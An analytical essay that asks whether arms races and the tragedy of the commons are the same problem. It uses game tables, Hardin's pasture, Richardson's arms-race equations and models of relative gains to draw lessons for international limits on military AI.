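# Arms Races and the Tragedy of the Commons: Whether They Differ, and What Follows for Limits on Military AI

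## The question, and the terms it is put in

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which the value of one side's forces depends on how they compare with a rival's. In a tragedy of the commons, users overuse a shared resource because each keeps the gain from taking more but bears only part of the loss. Both leave everyone worse off than they could have been, and textbooks often present them as examples of the same problem. Whether that is right matters to anyone who proposes limits on military AI, which includes AI used for targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, planning and command support.

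Suppose ten herders graze their own cattle on a pasture that nobody owns. A herder who adds a cow gets all the milk and meat from it, while the thinner grazing affects all ten herds. So the herder adds the cow, the other nine do the same, and in time the pasture feeds fewer animals than it did.

Now suppose two navies face each other across a sea, as Britain's and Germany's did before the First World War. Each has ten battleships. One builds five more in the hope of controlling the sea, and the other builds five to prevent that. Both now have fifteen, so each has paid for five ships without gaining an advantage over the other.

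In each case every party acted sensibly in its own interest, and a promise to stop would have helped everyone if everyone had kept it. But the harm seems to fall on different parties. An extra cow eats grass that its owner's other cows need, while an extra battleship costs its owner money and otherwise harms only the rival, whose position it was built to weaken. Do the herders and the navies go wrong in the same way?

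### Externalities, best responses and equilibrium

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a party ignores when it makes a choice. CORE Econ, an economics textbook, gives the example of antibiotics. A patient who takes them for a minor illness may recover sooner, but also helps to breed resistant bacteria that may kill someone else. The patient ignores that harm, just as each herder ignores the grass that the other nine lose.

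Two more terms come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's best response is the choice that serves them best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for all the players. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of international politics, uses both terms to work through the simplest games. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or "defect" (refuse to cooperate). Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each knows the other's ranking but has to choose without knowing the other's choice.

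### Two military games

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other. For two countries deciding whether to build more weapons, the rankings look like this, with country A's first in each cell and country B's second:

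| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. Building is A's best response in either case, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

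MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on international relations use these same rankings and give the Cold War as an example, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each kept building because neither could be sure that the other had stopped, and both ended up poorer and less secure. That explanation does not quite fit the table. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would build even if it knew that the other had stopped, so countries that build only because they are unsure of each other are playing a different game.

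That game is the stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and defects only if it expects defection. Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the original story, about hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to run after a rabbit alone. W. W. Norton gives a military version in which two states keep troops at their common border. Neither wants to attack, and keeping troops so close risks accidents, so both would most like a mutual withdrawal, but neither wants to be the only one to withdraw.

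| | B withdraws its troops | B keeps them at the border |
|---|---|---|
| **A withdraws its troops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A keeps them at the border** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This table swaps the 3s and 4s of the first table, which is enough to produce two equilibria. A's best response is to match B, withdrawing if B withdraws and staying if B stays. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

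Let *p* be A's trust in B, measured as A's estimate of the probability that B will show restraint, and treat the rankings as amounts (they are not, but it does no harm here). In the stag hunt, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from withdrawing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from staying. Withdrawing has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from holding back and 2 + 2*p* from building. Building stays ahead by 1 at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust helps. Lecture slides from the University of Macedonia list possible remedies: playing the game repeatedly, or changing the payoffs until joint restraint becomes an equilibrium, at which point the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

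An outside observer may find the two games hard to tell apart, because two countries that are both arming could be in the bottom right-hand cell of either table. The games differ in what each government would do if it were certain of the other's restraint, and governments have reasons to misstate that. Fear further complicates the distinction through what scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

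### Two senses of "coordination failure"

People often call both arms races and overgrazed pastures coordination failures. The phrase has a broad sense and a strict one, and comparing the two games shows why the distinction matters.

In the broad sense, a coordination failure is any case where separate choices leave everyone worse off than a feasible alternative would. Bowles and Chen (2025) use the term this way in *Coordination Failures*. They attribute such failures to uncompensated external effects, and their examples include overfishing, tax competition between nations and conspicuous consumption. Every prisoner's dilemma counts as a coordination failure in this sense, and the Macedonian slides accordingly describe coordination failure as occurring "with certainty" in such games.

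In the strict sense, a coordination failure means being stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes. This sense comes from work on unemployment. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, described economies that settle at a low level of activity "even though a better equilibrium exists". Everyone would gain if everyone produced more, and nobody would then want to go back, but no one gains by moving first.

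Two states in a prisoner's dilemma suffer a coordination failure only in the broad sense. Joint restraint would be better for both, but it is not an equilibrium, because each would be tempted to cheat. Two states in a stag hunt, each keeping troops at the border because it expects the other to, suffer a coordination failure in both senses. If they withdrew together, the withdrawal would hold without enforcement as long as each kept trusting the other. It is therefore correct to call arms races and overgrazing "coordination failures" in the broad sense, but the label doesn't tell us whether the parties need reassurance or enforcement.

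### Hardin's pasture and the nuclear arms race

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist, described the example of a shared pasture in 1833, and the biologist Garrett Hardin made it a standard reference in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In Hardin's version, the pasture is open to all, and for centuries war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle low enough for the grass to recover. Then life becomes more settled, and each herder considers what one more animal would be worth. The gain is nearly +1, because the owner keeps all the proceeds of selling it. The damage from overgrazing falls on all the herders, so the owner's share is "only a fraction of −1". Each herder therefore keeps adding animals.

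Taken literally, those numbers leave the herders as a group about even, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1. The argument works only if an extra animal does more total damage than the gain it brings. If the damage is *d* and there are *n* herders, each herder keeps adding animals as long as *d*/*n* is below 1, but the group loses whenever *d* is above 1. With ten herders and a *d* of 2, the owner gains 1 and bears 0.2 of the damage, while the group has a net loss of 1. Herders therefore keep adding animals at the group's expense when *d* is between 1 and *n*, a range that widens as more herders share the pasture.

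Hardin did not think appeals to conscience could help, since people who heeded them would lose out to those who did not. He thought private property could protect land, but nobody can easily fence air and water, so for those he wanted laws or taxes, an approach he summed up as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The essay was mainly about human population growth. In *Cold War Pastures*, a history of the essay, Locher (2013) connects its emphasis on coercion with Hardin's lifelong support for eugenics.

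Locher also reports that historians, sociologists and anthropologists later found forests, pastures and fisheries that people had used in common for centuries without destroying them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom built a theory of self-government on such cases. Economists, Locher adds, objected that Hardin had confused common property, which a group owns and can regulate, with open access, where anyone may take anything. The objection is sound, so Hardin's pasture can stand only for a commons without rules.

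Hardin's essay begins with nuclear weapons, quoting Wiesner and York (1964), *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had directed research and engineering at the Pentagon. They wrote that both sides in the arms race faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that this dilemma had "no technical solution". As evidence, they gave estimates that a Soviet attack would have caused American casualties in the millions in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the later 1950s, and perhaps 100 million by 1964, even though American military power had grown throughout. Defences had not reversed the trend. When the United States developed the Nike-Zeus system to shoot down incoming warheads, designers of offensive missiles came up with decoys and multiple warheads, and the Americans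 abandoned Nike-Zeus before deploying it.

Hardin's link between the arms race and the commons was more than coincidence, but looser than people sometimes suppose. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values, and argued that population growth, like the arms race, had no such solution. Hardin added that whether Wiesner and York were right about weapons was "not the concern of the present article", and never called the arms race a commons. The "no technical solution" class also includes the problem of winning at tic-tac-toe against a competent opponent, so membership is weak evidence that two problems share a structure. Locher reads a stronger analogy into the opening of Hardin's article, in which new food supplies speed up population growth just as new weapons increase the threat.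 That reading is consistent with Hardin's general argument, though Hardin does not state the analogy explicitly.

Hardin also left out Wiesner and York's conclusion. They were "optimistic" that a solution existed outside technology, and they saw a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, with inspection, as a step towards disarmament. This is similar to Hardin's own preference for restraint that the parties agree on and enforce.

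Game theory provided a second link. Lloyd's herders overgraze because they do not notice the small harm that each animal does, whereas Hardin's do so knowingly. Locher attributes the change to Hardin's reading of game theorists and of writers on conflict such as Anatol Rapoport. According to E-International Relations, RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, first studied the prisoner's dilemma because of its implications for the nuclear arms race.

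### Three possible answers

Arms races and tragedies of the commons may be the same problem. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter from UEN Pressbooks, traces the problems of fisheries, rangelands and the climate to a prisoner's dilemma, and the MIT slides list climate change next to Cold War arming. If both problems are the same game, lessons from managing fisheries should apply to weapons, and there are mathematical arguments that they do.

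Arms races and the tragedy of the commons may instead be different problems with similar outcomes. Fishers who exhaust a fishery all lose the same fish, whereas a state in an arms race wants its rival to be weaker. On this view, a remedy that works for a fishery could fail between rival states, or even make matters worse.

The remaining possibility is that real cases combine rivalry and shared loss in different proportions. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) includes both in its definition of an arms race, in which states compete to gain "the upper hand" and the danger of mutual destruction arises as "an unintended by-product".

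For military AI, the choice between these answers affects what an agreement would contain. Autonomous weapons, for example, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. If the main problem is a danger all sides share, such as these weapons starting a fight nobody ordered, an agreement could limit the dangerous practice and leave the balance of forces alone. If the main problem is the contest for advantage, the agreement has to limit capabilities, and each government will ask how it compares with its rivals afterwards. Two dominant rivals might settle such a contest between themselves, but if any user can set off the danger, every user needs to join, including those who might expand while others cut back. Inspection may be the hardest part. Checking that a weapon has a working safeguard could require less access than measuring how well it fights. Enough access to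 prove compliance may also reveal military weaknesses, so a government that fears losing its advantage has the most reason to keep inspectors out.

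## Shared losses and relative gains: the two payoff structures

The rankings in a game table show which outcomes a player prefers, but not the sources of the gains and losses. Two examples, one about a pasture and one about a rivalry, show those sources with invented amounts chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

### Two herders on one pasture

Two herders share a pasture. When *X* animals are grazing in total, each animal earns its owner 12 − *X*, so a herder with *x* animals earns *x*(12 − *X*). With six animals on the pasture, each animal earns 6. Adding a seventh lowers that to 5 for every animal.

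Suppose each herder has three animals and so earns 3 × 6, or 18. If one adds a fourth, that herder earns 4 × 5, or 20, and the other earns 3 × 5, or 15. The new animal brings in 5 but reduces what each of its owner's other three earns by 1, for a net gain of 2. It also reduces what each of the neighbour's three earns by 1, a loss of 3 that the owner does not count. Together the herders are worse off by 1.

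The neighbour can now raise their earnings from 15 to 16 by adding a fourth animal too. Both then have four animals and each earn 16. Neither gains by changing that number, because with the neighbour at four, a herder would earn 15 from either three or five animals.

| | B grazes 3 | B grazes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A grazes 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **A grazes 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

### Two states and their forces

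Now suppose two states each have a payoff of 6(own arms − rival's arms) − (own arms)²/2. In the first term, each unit of lead adds 6 and each unit of shortfall subtracts 6. The second term is the cost of the arms. Each unit costs more than the last, because the first units use money the state will hardly miss and later ones use money it needs for other things. The sixth unit costs 5.5 and the seventh 6.5. Each unit is worth 6, so the state builds six and stops.

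Each state builds six units of arms whatever its rival does, because the rival's arms reduce its payoff by the same amount however many it builds itself. This is a simplification, since real states often react to a rival's forces. If A builds six and B builds none, A gets 36 − 18 = 18 and B gets −36. If both build six, neither gains an advantage and each loses the 18 it spent.

| | B builds 0 | B builds 6 |
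|---|---|---|
| **A builds 0** | 0, 0 | −36, 18 |
| **A builds 6** | 18, −36 | −18, −18 |

### Total and difference

Both tables become the same prisoner's dilemma when their amounts are replaced with ranks from 4 to 1, which is why textbooks can use one game for both problems. But the amounts in the two tables come from different things.

Fixing the total at six and changing how the parties divide it illustrates this. Two herders with three animals each earn 18 apiece, or 36 together. If one has five and the other has one, they earn 30 and 6, which is still 36, because their combined earnings depend only on the total number of animals. Two states with three units of arms each get −4.5 apiece, or −9 together. If one has five and the other has one, the first gets 11.5 and the second gets −24.5. One state now dominates the other, and their combined loss has grown to 13.

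A herder would gain just as much from a fourth animal if the neighbour lost nothing by it. In the arms example, a state gains 6 from one more unit only because its rival loses 6, so a weapon that made no difference to the rival would be worth nothing.

A herder alone on the pasture would still graze six animals and earn 36, the most that two herders can earn between them. The loss therefore comes from dividing the pasture among users who each ignore the others, and it grows with the number of users. Two herders who act separately earn 32 of the possible 36, while ten (if animals could be divided into fractions) would graze nearly eleven animals in total and earn about 12 between them. By contrast, a state with no rival has nobody to be ahead of, so the first part of its payoff disappears, the cost remains, and its best choice is to have no arms. A state with an unarmed rival would build six,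 because it still has someone to dominate.

Herders who agree on a limit would therefore set it at six animals, whereas the two states would do best with no arms. One state's lead is the other's shortfall, so the two cancel when added together, leaving only the cost of the arms.

The losses differ in kind as well. At four animals each, every animal earns 4 instead of a possible 6 because the grass is thinner. The formula covers a single season, but on a real pasture the damage may last into the next. When two states both build six units, neither damages anything the other uses. Their forces offset each other, so each state loses the money it spent. Real arms can also endanger both sides at once, for instance through nuclear war, but this payoff leaves out that shared loss.

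### Frank's positional externalities

An extra animal and an extra weapon both involve externalities. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, the economist Robert Frank (2004) called costs that work through comparison positional externalities. A positional good is one whose value depends on how it compares with others of its kind, and a positional externality occurs when new purchases change the standard of comparison for everyone else. If some job candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the others make a poorer impression and may have to spend as much themselves. Once they all have, each has the same chance of getting the job as before.

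Some goods are more positional than others. Frank illustrates this with two choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks' holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Frank infers that people spend too much on housing and take too little leisure, because they compete over housing but not over leisure.

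Frank calls this conflict "structurally identical" to the one in a military arms race. A country divides its resources between arms and domestic consumption. Consuming less than a rival may be uncomfortable, but being less well armed "could spell the end of political independence". Relative position therefore matters more for arms than for consumption, and both countries shift resources from consumption to arms without either becoming more secure.

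If comparison mattered equally in the two areas, Frank adds, there would be no arms race, because the appeal of having more arms than the rival would exactly offset the penalty of consuming less. Frank gives this argument in words, but a small change to the arms example reproduces it. Suppose the two countries have equal resources and each unit of arms uses up one unit of consumption. Suppose also that each unit by which a country's consumption falls behind its rival's lowers its payoff by *t*. A one-unit lead in arms now means a one-unit shortfall in consumption, so the lead is worth 6 − *t* instead of 6, and each country builds 6 − *t* units. When *t* is 0, this is the original race. When *t* is 2, each builds four units and loses 8, and when *t* is 6, neither builds anything. An arms race therefore requires the countries to care more about how they compare in arms than about how they compare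 in whatever they give up to build them.

In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein challenge that condition in Frank's domestic argument, objecting that his case for taxing consumption requires leisure and government activity to be much less positional than the things he would tax. They call that assumption shaky. It looks safer for states, since a country can survive being poorer than its neighbour more easily than it can survive conquest, but it is not entirely safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser, writing in GW Research (2012), defines power as the resources a state can draw on to build military forces, and notes that a state with more of them than its adversary is better placed to win an arms race. A government that falls behind economically may therefore be weaker militarily later. So *t* is above zero, though probably far below 6 for a state that fears attack soon.

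Frank's preferred remedy is a tax modelled on pollution charges, and Frank traces pollution to a similar gap in incentives. In principle, a tax would work in both examples here. A charge of 3 per animal, equal to the harm one more animal does to a neighbour with three, would keep each herder at three. A charge of 6 per unit of arms would keep both states at zero. The theory of externalities thus covers both problems. But while a village can collect a grazing fee, two rival states have no higher authority to collect a fee on battleships.

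### Does a state want to be ahead, or to be safe?

The arms example assumes that states value a lead for its own sake. One can object that states want safety, which is an absolute condition, and compare forces only because their safety depends on the comparison. Frank makes much the same point about cars. Someone who buys a light car in the United States shares the road with vehicles of 6,000 or 7,500 pounds, and a collision with one of these is about five times as likely to be fatal. A family can therefore want a heavier car without envying anybody, but that car makes the road more dangerous for other families whatever the motive for buying it.

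Scholars of international relations have argued over a version of this question for decades. Realists hold that states worry about gaining less than their rivals, while liberals hold that states pursue whatever leaves them better off. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that liberals had misunderstood how cooperation is hindered by anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, Grieco brought relative gains into the prisoner's dilemma, and Duncan Snidal then found that they hinder cooperation between two states less when other states are outside the deal. The summary disputes that result for public goods with many participants. Snidal's result fits deals that strengthen both partners, but a joint cut in arms weakens both against any third state, so outsiders would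 make it harder.

Miller (2024) argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the two camps mostly disagree about assumptions over what states want, which no evidence could settle. Miller prefers the approach of the political scientist Robert Powell, who explained how much a state cares about its rival's gains as an effect of its security environment, rather than assuming it.

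In the arms example, this means that the 6, the weight on each unit of lead or shortfall, can change. If the weight is *w*, each state builds *w* units and, when both have done so, loses *w*²/2. If *w* falls from 6 to 3, each state builds half as much and loses 4.5, a quarter of what it lost before. This can happen without either government becoming less selfish or more trusting.

Several things could lower *w* by making a shortfall in arms less dangerous. Glaser points to distance, especially across water, and to nuclear weapons, which let a state deter a much richer and more powerful adversary with the threat of retaliation. Jervis (1978) argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

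The objection can also change which game the states are playing. A critique of Frank in Mises Daily, the outlet of an institute that campaigns for free markets, distinguishes people who want to keep up with their neighbours from people who want to get ahead of them. Those who only want to keep up can stop at parity. If the two states are like this, a state that falls behind still loses 6 per unit of shortfall, but a state that leads gains nothing from it. If both hold back, each still gets 0. A state that builds six units alone now gets −18 instead of 18, so it has no reason to build unless it expects the other to. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where trust matters as it did for the troops at the border. Each state again does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one half.

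But parity does not always mean having no arms. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds, and eliminates the defender, if the attacker has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms. If the states are patient and want each other's territory enough to pay for arms, they build to the first level at which neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If the required multiple is 1.5, that level is three units each. At two each, a third unit would be enough to win, but at three each, a fourth gives a ratio of only 4 to 3. If attack is easier and the multiple is 1.1, they build eleven each.

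In Fearon's model, states stop arming when they have enough, and even matched arms have some use because they protect each side against a sudden move by the other. An agreement that cut both sides from three units to one would save money but leave each able to win by building first. The lower matched level is therefore more dangerous, which cannot happen when only the difference in arms counts. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous* draws a related distinction between build-ups that a state's circumstances require, where arming is its best policy, and build-ups that fit its circumstances badly, which are the ones to criticise. Even the state that ends at −18 in the first arms example chose correctly, given that its rival had built, and its arming was wasteful only compared with what the two could have done together.

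Even when states arm for safety, their spending creates a need for more arms. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes two states that arm to deter each other. The spending makes peace on existing terms worth less to each of them, so attack becomes relatively more attractive and each needs still more arms to deter the other. This happens even if neither is mistaken or unsure about what the other wants.

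Some realists would say that this matters little in practice. Rosato (2026) concludes in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, *w* stays high among the strongest states, and it hardly matters whether they want a lead for itself or for safety. This argument has some force because a war can be final. Miller notes that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once either player can wipe out the other. A herder can punish a cheat next season, but a state that might not survive its mistake cannot count on a next time. Miller also faults realists, however, for using a constant to explain something that varies. Anarchy is always present, so it cannot by itself explain why the same rivals arm quickly in one decade and slowly in another. Rosato's finding is a reason to expect *w* to be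 high among great powers, but it does not show that nothing can lower it.

Relative gains can matter on the pasture too. Miller argues that any good worth fighting over can be divided, and that a better share for one side is a worse share for the other. Once the herders agree on six animals, they have to decide who owns them. Neither will accept less than the 16 they would each earn without a deal, so they are bargaining over the 4 that restraint adds. Yet Miller goes too far in treating every gain as relative, because both herders earn more with three animals each than they did with four.

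Suppose, though, that each herder cared only about earning more than the other. If both had four animals, one could increase its herd to six. That herder's earnings would fall from 16 to 12, but the neighbour's would fall from 16 to 8. The neighbour would then also go to six, and with twelve animals on the grass neither would earn anything. The pasture is the same as before, but the herders now behave like the two states and do far more damage than they did when each cared only about their own income.

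## How rivals respond when one side holds back

In the arms example, each state builds six units whatever its rival does, so neither would respond if the other disarmed alone. Real governments watch each other's forces, and herders notice how much grass their neighbours leave, so what a party gains or loses by holding back depends partly on what the others do next.

Economists describe such responses with two terms from the study of competing firms. Choices are strategic complements if more by one side makes the other want more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want less. Prices are often complements, since a shop that cuts its prices puts pressure on the shop next door to cut too. Output levels are often substitutes, since a mine that doubles production lowers the price of copper and gives other mines less reason to dig. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) argue in *Conflict Games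 with Payoff Uncertainty* that the distinction is just as useful for conflicts between states. When one state cuts its arms, a rival does the same if the choices are complements and expands its own if they are substitutes.

### Offsetting expansion on the pasture

A herder with *x* animals, whose neighbour has *y*, earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*). Earnings peak when a little more grazing would add nothing, at 12 − 2*x* − *y* = 0, so the herder's best response is *x* = (12 − *y*)/2. If the neighbour has four animals, the best response is also four, which is why four each was an equilibrium.

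Suppose one herder cuts from four animals to three and stays there. If animals can be divided into fractions, the neighbour's best response rises from 4 to 4.5, which cancels half of the cut. The restrained herder's earnings fall from 16 to 15 at first, then to 13.5 when the neighbour expands. The neighbour's earnings rise from 16 to 20.25. Their combined earnings rise by 1.75, but the neighbour gets all of that, plus the 2.5 that the restrained herder loses.

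The offset grows with the number of herders. If *m* other herders all adjust, together they replace *m*/(*m* + 1) of the cut. One neighbour replaces half of it and nine replace nine tenths, so a herder who cuts back alone on a crowded pasture barely reduces total grazing.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, published one of the first mathematical models of an arms race in 1919. If *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, the speed at which each level changes is

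d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constant *g* stands for grievance or ambition, which would make a state arm even if its rival had no arms.

If *k* = 1, *a* = 2 and *g* = 4 for both sides, the first state stops building when 2*x* = *y* + 4, so its arms settle at (*y* + 4)/2. The second state responds to the first in the same way, and both end up at 4. If one then cuts its arms to 3 and stays there, the other moves towards 3.5, a cut half as large.

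The herders also settled at four each, but when one cut back by 1, the other increased by one half. A little more grazing is worth 12 − 2*x* − *y* to a herder, while a state in Richardson's model builds at a rate of 4 − 2*x* + *y*, where *x* is one's own amount and *y* is the other side's. The responses are the same size but have opposite signs because *y* is subtracted in the first formula and added in the second. A neighbor's extra animals leave less grass for a herder's own, while a rival's extra arms make a state's own seem more necessary.

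In these examples, the total falls by 1.5 when a state cuts its arms by one unit, but by only 0.5 when a herder removes one animal. This is surprising, because one might expect herders to copy a neighbour's restraint and states to exploit an enemy's.

The state that cuts, however, starts one unit behind, and although its rival gradually reduces its own arms, the gap never falls below half a unit. Unlike a herder, who earns less by falling behind, the state may be attacked before its rival has finished adjusting. If the state stops holding to the cut and goes back to reacting as before, both states return to four units, because *k*, *a* and *g* have not changed. To settle at two each, both would have to halve *g*.

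Some races never settle. Adding the two equations shows that the total, *s* = *x* + *y*, changes at a rate of (*k* − *a*)*s* + 2*g*. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the total settles at 2*g*/(*a* − *k*). If *k* is larger, the total grows faster as it rises. With *k* = 3, *a* = 2 and *g* = 4, it grows at a rate of 16 when each state has four units and 24 when each has eight. The race is therefore stable only if *k* < *a* or, for two states with different coefficients, only if the product of their *k*s is smaller than the product of their *a*s.

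A race with strong reactions can also end in disarmament. With *k* = 3 and *a* = 2 as before, but *g* = −4, each state would rather have no arms if its rival had none. The total now changes at a rate of *s* − 8, so it grows when it is above eight and shrinks when it is below. Two states with 4.5 units each have a total of nine, so their arms grow without limit. If one of them cuts two units, the total drops to seven. That state rebuilds a little at first, but then both disarm completely. Any single cut of more than one unit would also reverse the race.

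Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in Richardson's model react automatically rather than make choices. The equations describe how a government responds but not why. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, partly filled this gap by adding payoffs to the model and asking which of the familiar games would result. Whether a real government would match a rival's cut depends on why it was arming.

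### Fear and the desire for advantage

The usual explanation for arms being complements is the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas a British naval victory would bring Britain no nearer to Berlin. That was true, but British ships could still seize Germany's colonies and trade.

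Jervis distinguishes between building arms to avoid being exploited and building them to exploit the other side. In a stag hunt only the first motive applies, while in a prisoner's dilemma both do. When a rival cuts its arms, a government that arms purely from fear has less to fear and can cut too, but a government that wants an advantage sees a chance to gain one.

Documents do not always show whether a state is seeking safety or an advantage. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a good deal of money to no effect. The memorandum therefore recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither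 would build. Comparing that outcome with building alone would have shown whether Britain wanted safety or an advantage.

Governments also misread each other. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, objecting to the treaty proves bad intentions, so a frightened rival looks like an aggressive one. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances.

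The danger of holding back also varies. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding whether to build. Americans who opposed a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb thought their country was in that position. The programme's supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A state can also try to make holding back less dangerous for its rival. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to act out of fear.

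### Which preferences produce a race

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) studied how states might reduce arms races that arise from different preferences. They named each state's preferences after a game, since two rivals may not have the same ones. Besides the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, two common patterns are Deadlock and Chicken. In Deadlock, a state would rather race than have both sides hold back. Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Each most wants to drive straight on while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash.

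| Pattern | Best response if the rival holds back | Best response if the rival builds | Prefers joint restraint to a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Hold back | Build | Yes |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Build | Build | Yes |
| **Deadlock** | Build | Build | No |
| **Chicken** | Build | Hold back | Yes |

Downs and colleagues excluded the game of Chicken as "not a realistic model for an arms race as continual defection". A state with Chicken preferences would stop building once it was sure that its rival would continue, so the race would end. They added that some of the games they excluded can still lead to races when states have imperfect information.

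In a single round, only a state with stag hunt preferences copies restraint. Repetition can produce the same response in a prisoner's dilemma if each state makes its restraint depend on the other's. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thinks this approach suits military budgets, because governments set them repeatedly under similar conditions. It does not suit surprise attacks, because an attack changes all the later rounds. Each state must also notice what its rival has done and respond in kind. Responding can be politically difficult, because arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one.

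None of this helps in Deadlock, where the two sides have no shared interest in a limit. Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider whether a conflict is a Deadlock before asking why cooperation failed. The advice is sound for arms races because a government that wants a race may still find it useful to blame its rival's mistrust.

### How a small doubt can start a race

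Two governments with stag hunt preferences should be able to avoid a race if each knows what the other wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed how a race can start when they do not. In their model, each government decides whether to build a new weapon and knows its own cost of building, *c*, but not the other's. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*, which is more than any possible cost of building. One that builds alone gets a small benefit, *μ*, minus its cost. If neither builds, both get 0.

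A government whose cost of building is below *μ* builds no matter what it expects its rival to do. All the others would most like neither side to build. Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.08, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then only 1% of governments would build regardless of what they expect.

A government that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* will build if its own cost of building is below 10*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1%, this threshold is about 0.18, and 2.2% of governments have costs below it. Each government can work this out, so *p* is at least 2.2%, which raises the share that will build to 3.8%, then 5.7%, and so on. After fourteen steps the share reaches 100%. A race is then certain, even though there is a 98% chance that neither government is committed to building and that both would have preferred mutual restraint.

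The result depends on how costs are distributed. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less. A race is certain, however small *μ* is, if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every possible cost. The evenly spread costs meet this condition, because *F*(*c*) × *d* is 1.25*c*. If low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the chain can stop, because a government partway up the scale can judge the risk too small to justify arming even if it assumes that everyone with a lower cost will build. The chain also depends on each government being unsure of the other's cost. If both governments know one side's cost, and committed governments are rare, there is again an equilibrium in which both almost always hold back.

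Jervis thought such spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand them. In this model, leaders understand the spiral and know everything except each other's costs, but this does not help them escape it.

Talking can help even when nothing enforces what governments say and each has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium with three groups. Governments with the lowest costs, including the committed ones, say "Dove" and then build. Those with slightly higher costs say "Hawk". The rest, the great majority when *μ* is small, say "Dove" and mean it. If both governments say "Dove", the sincere ones hold back. If both say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has revealed that it is willing to match the other's restraint. If the messages differ, both build.

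Governments in the middle group care most about matching the other side, so they say "Hawk" to remove the uncertainty. This also stops fear from spreading through them to other governments. A sincere government that hears "Dove" then need only worry that the other side is one of the few that lie. As committed builders become rarer, the probability of a race falls from one to almost zero.

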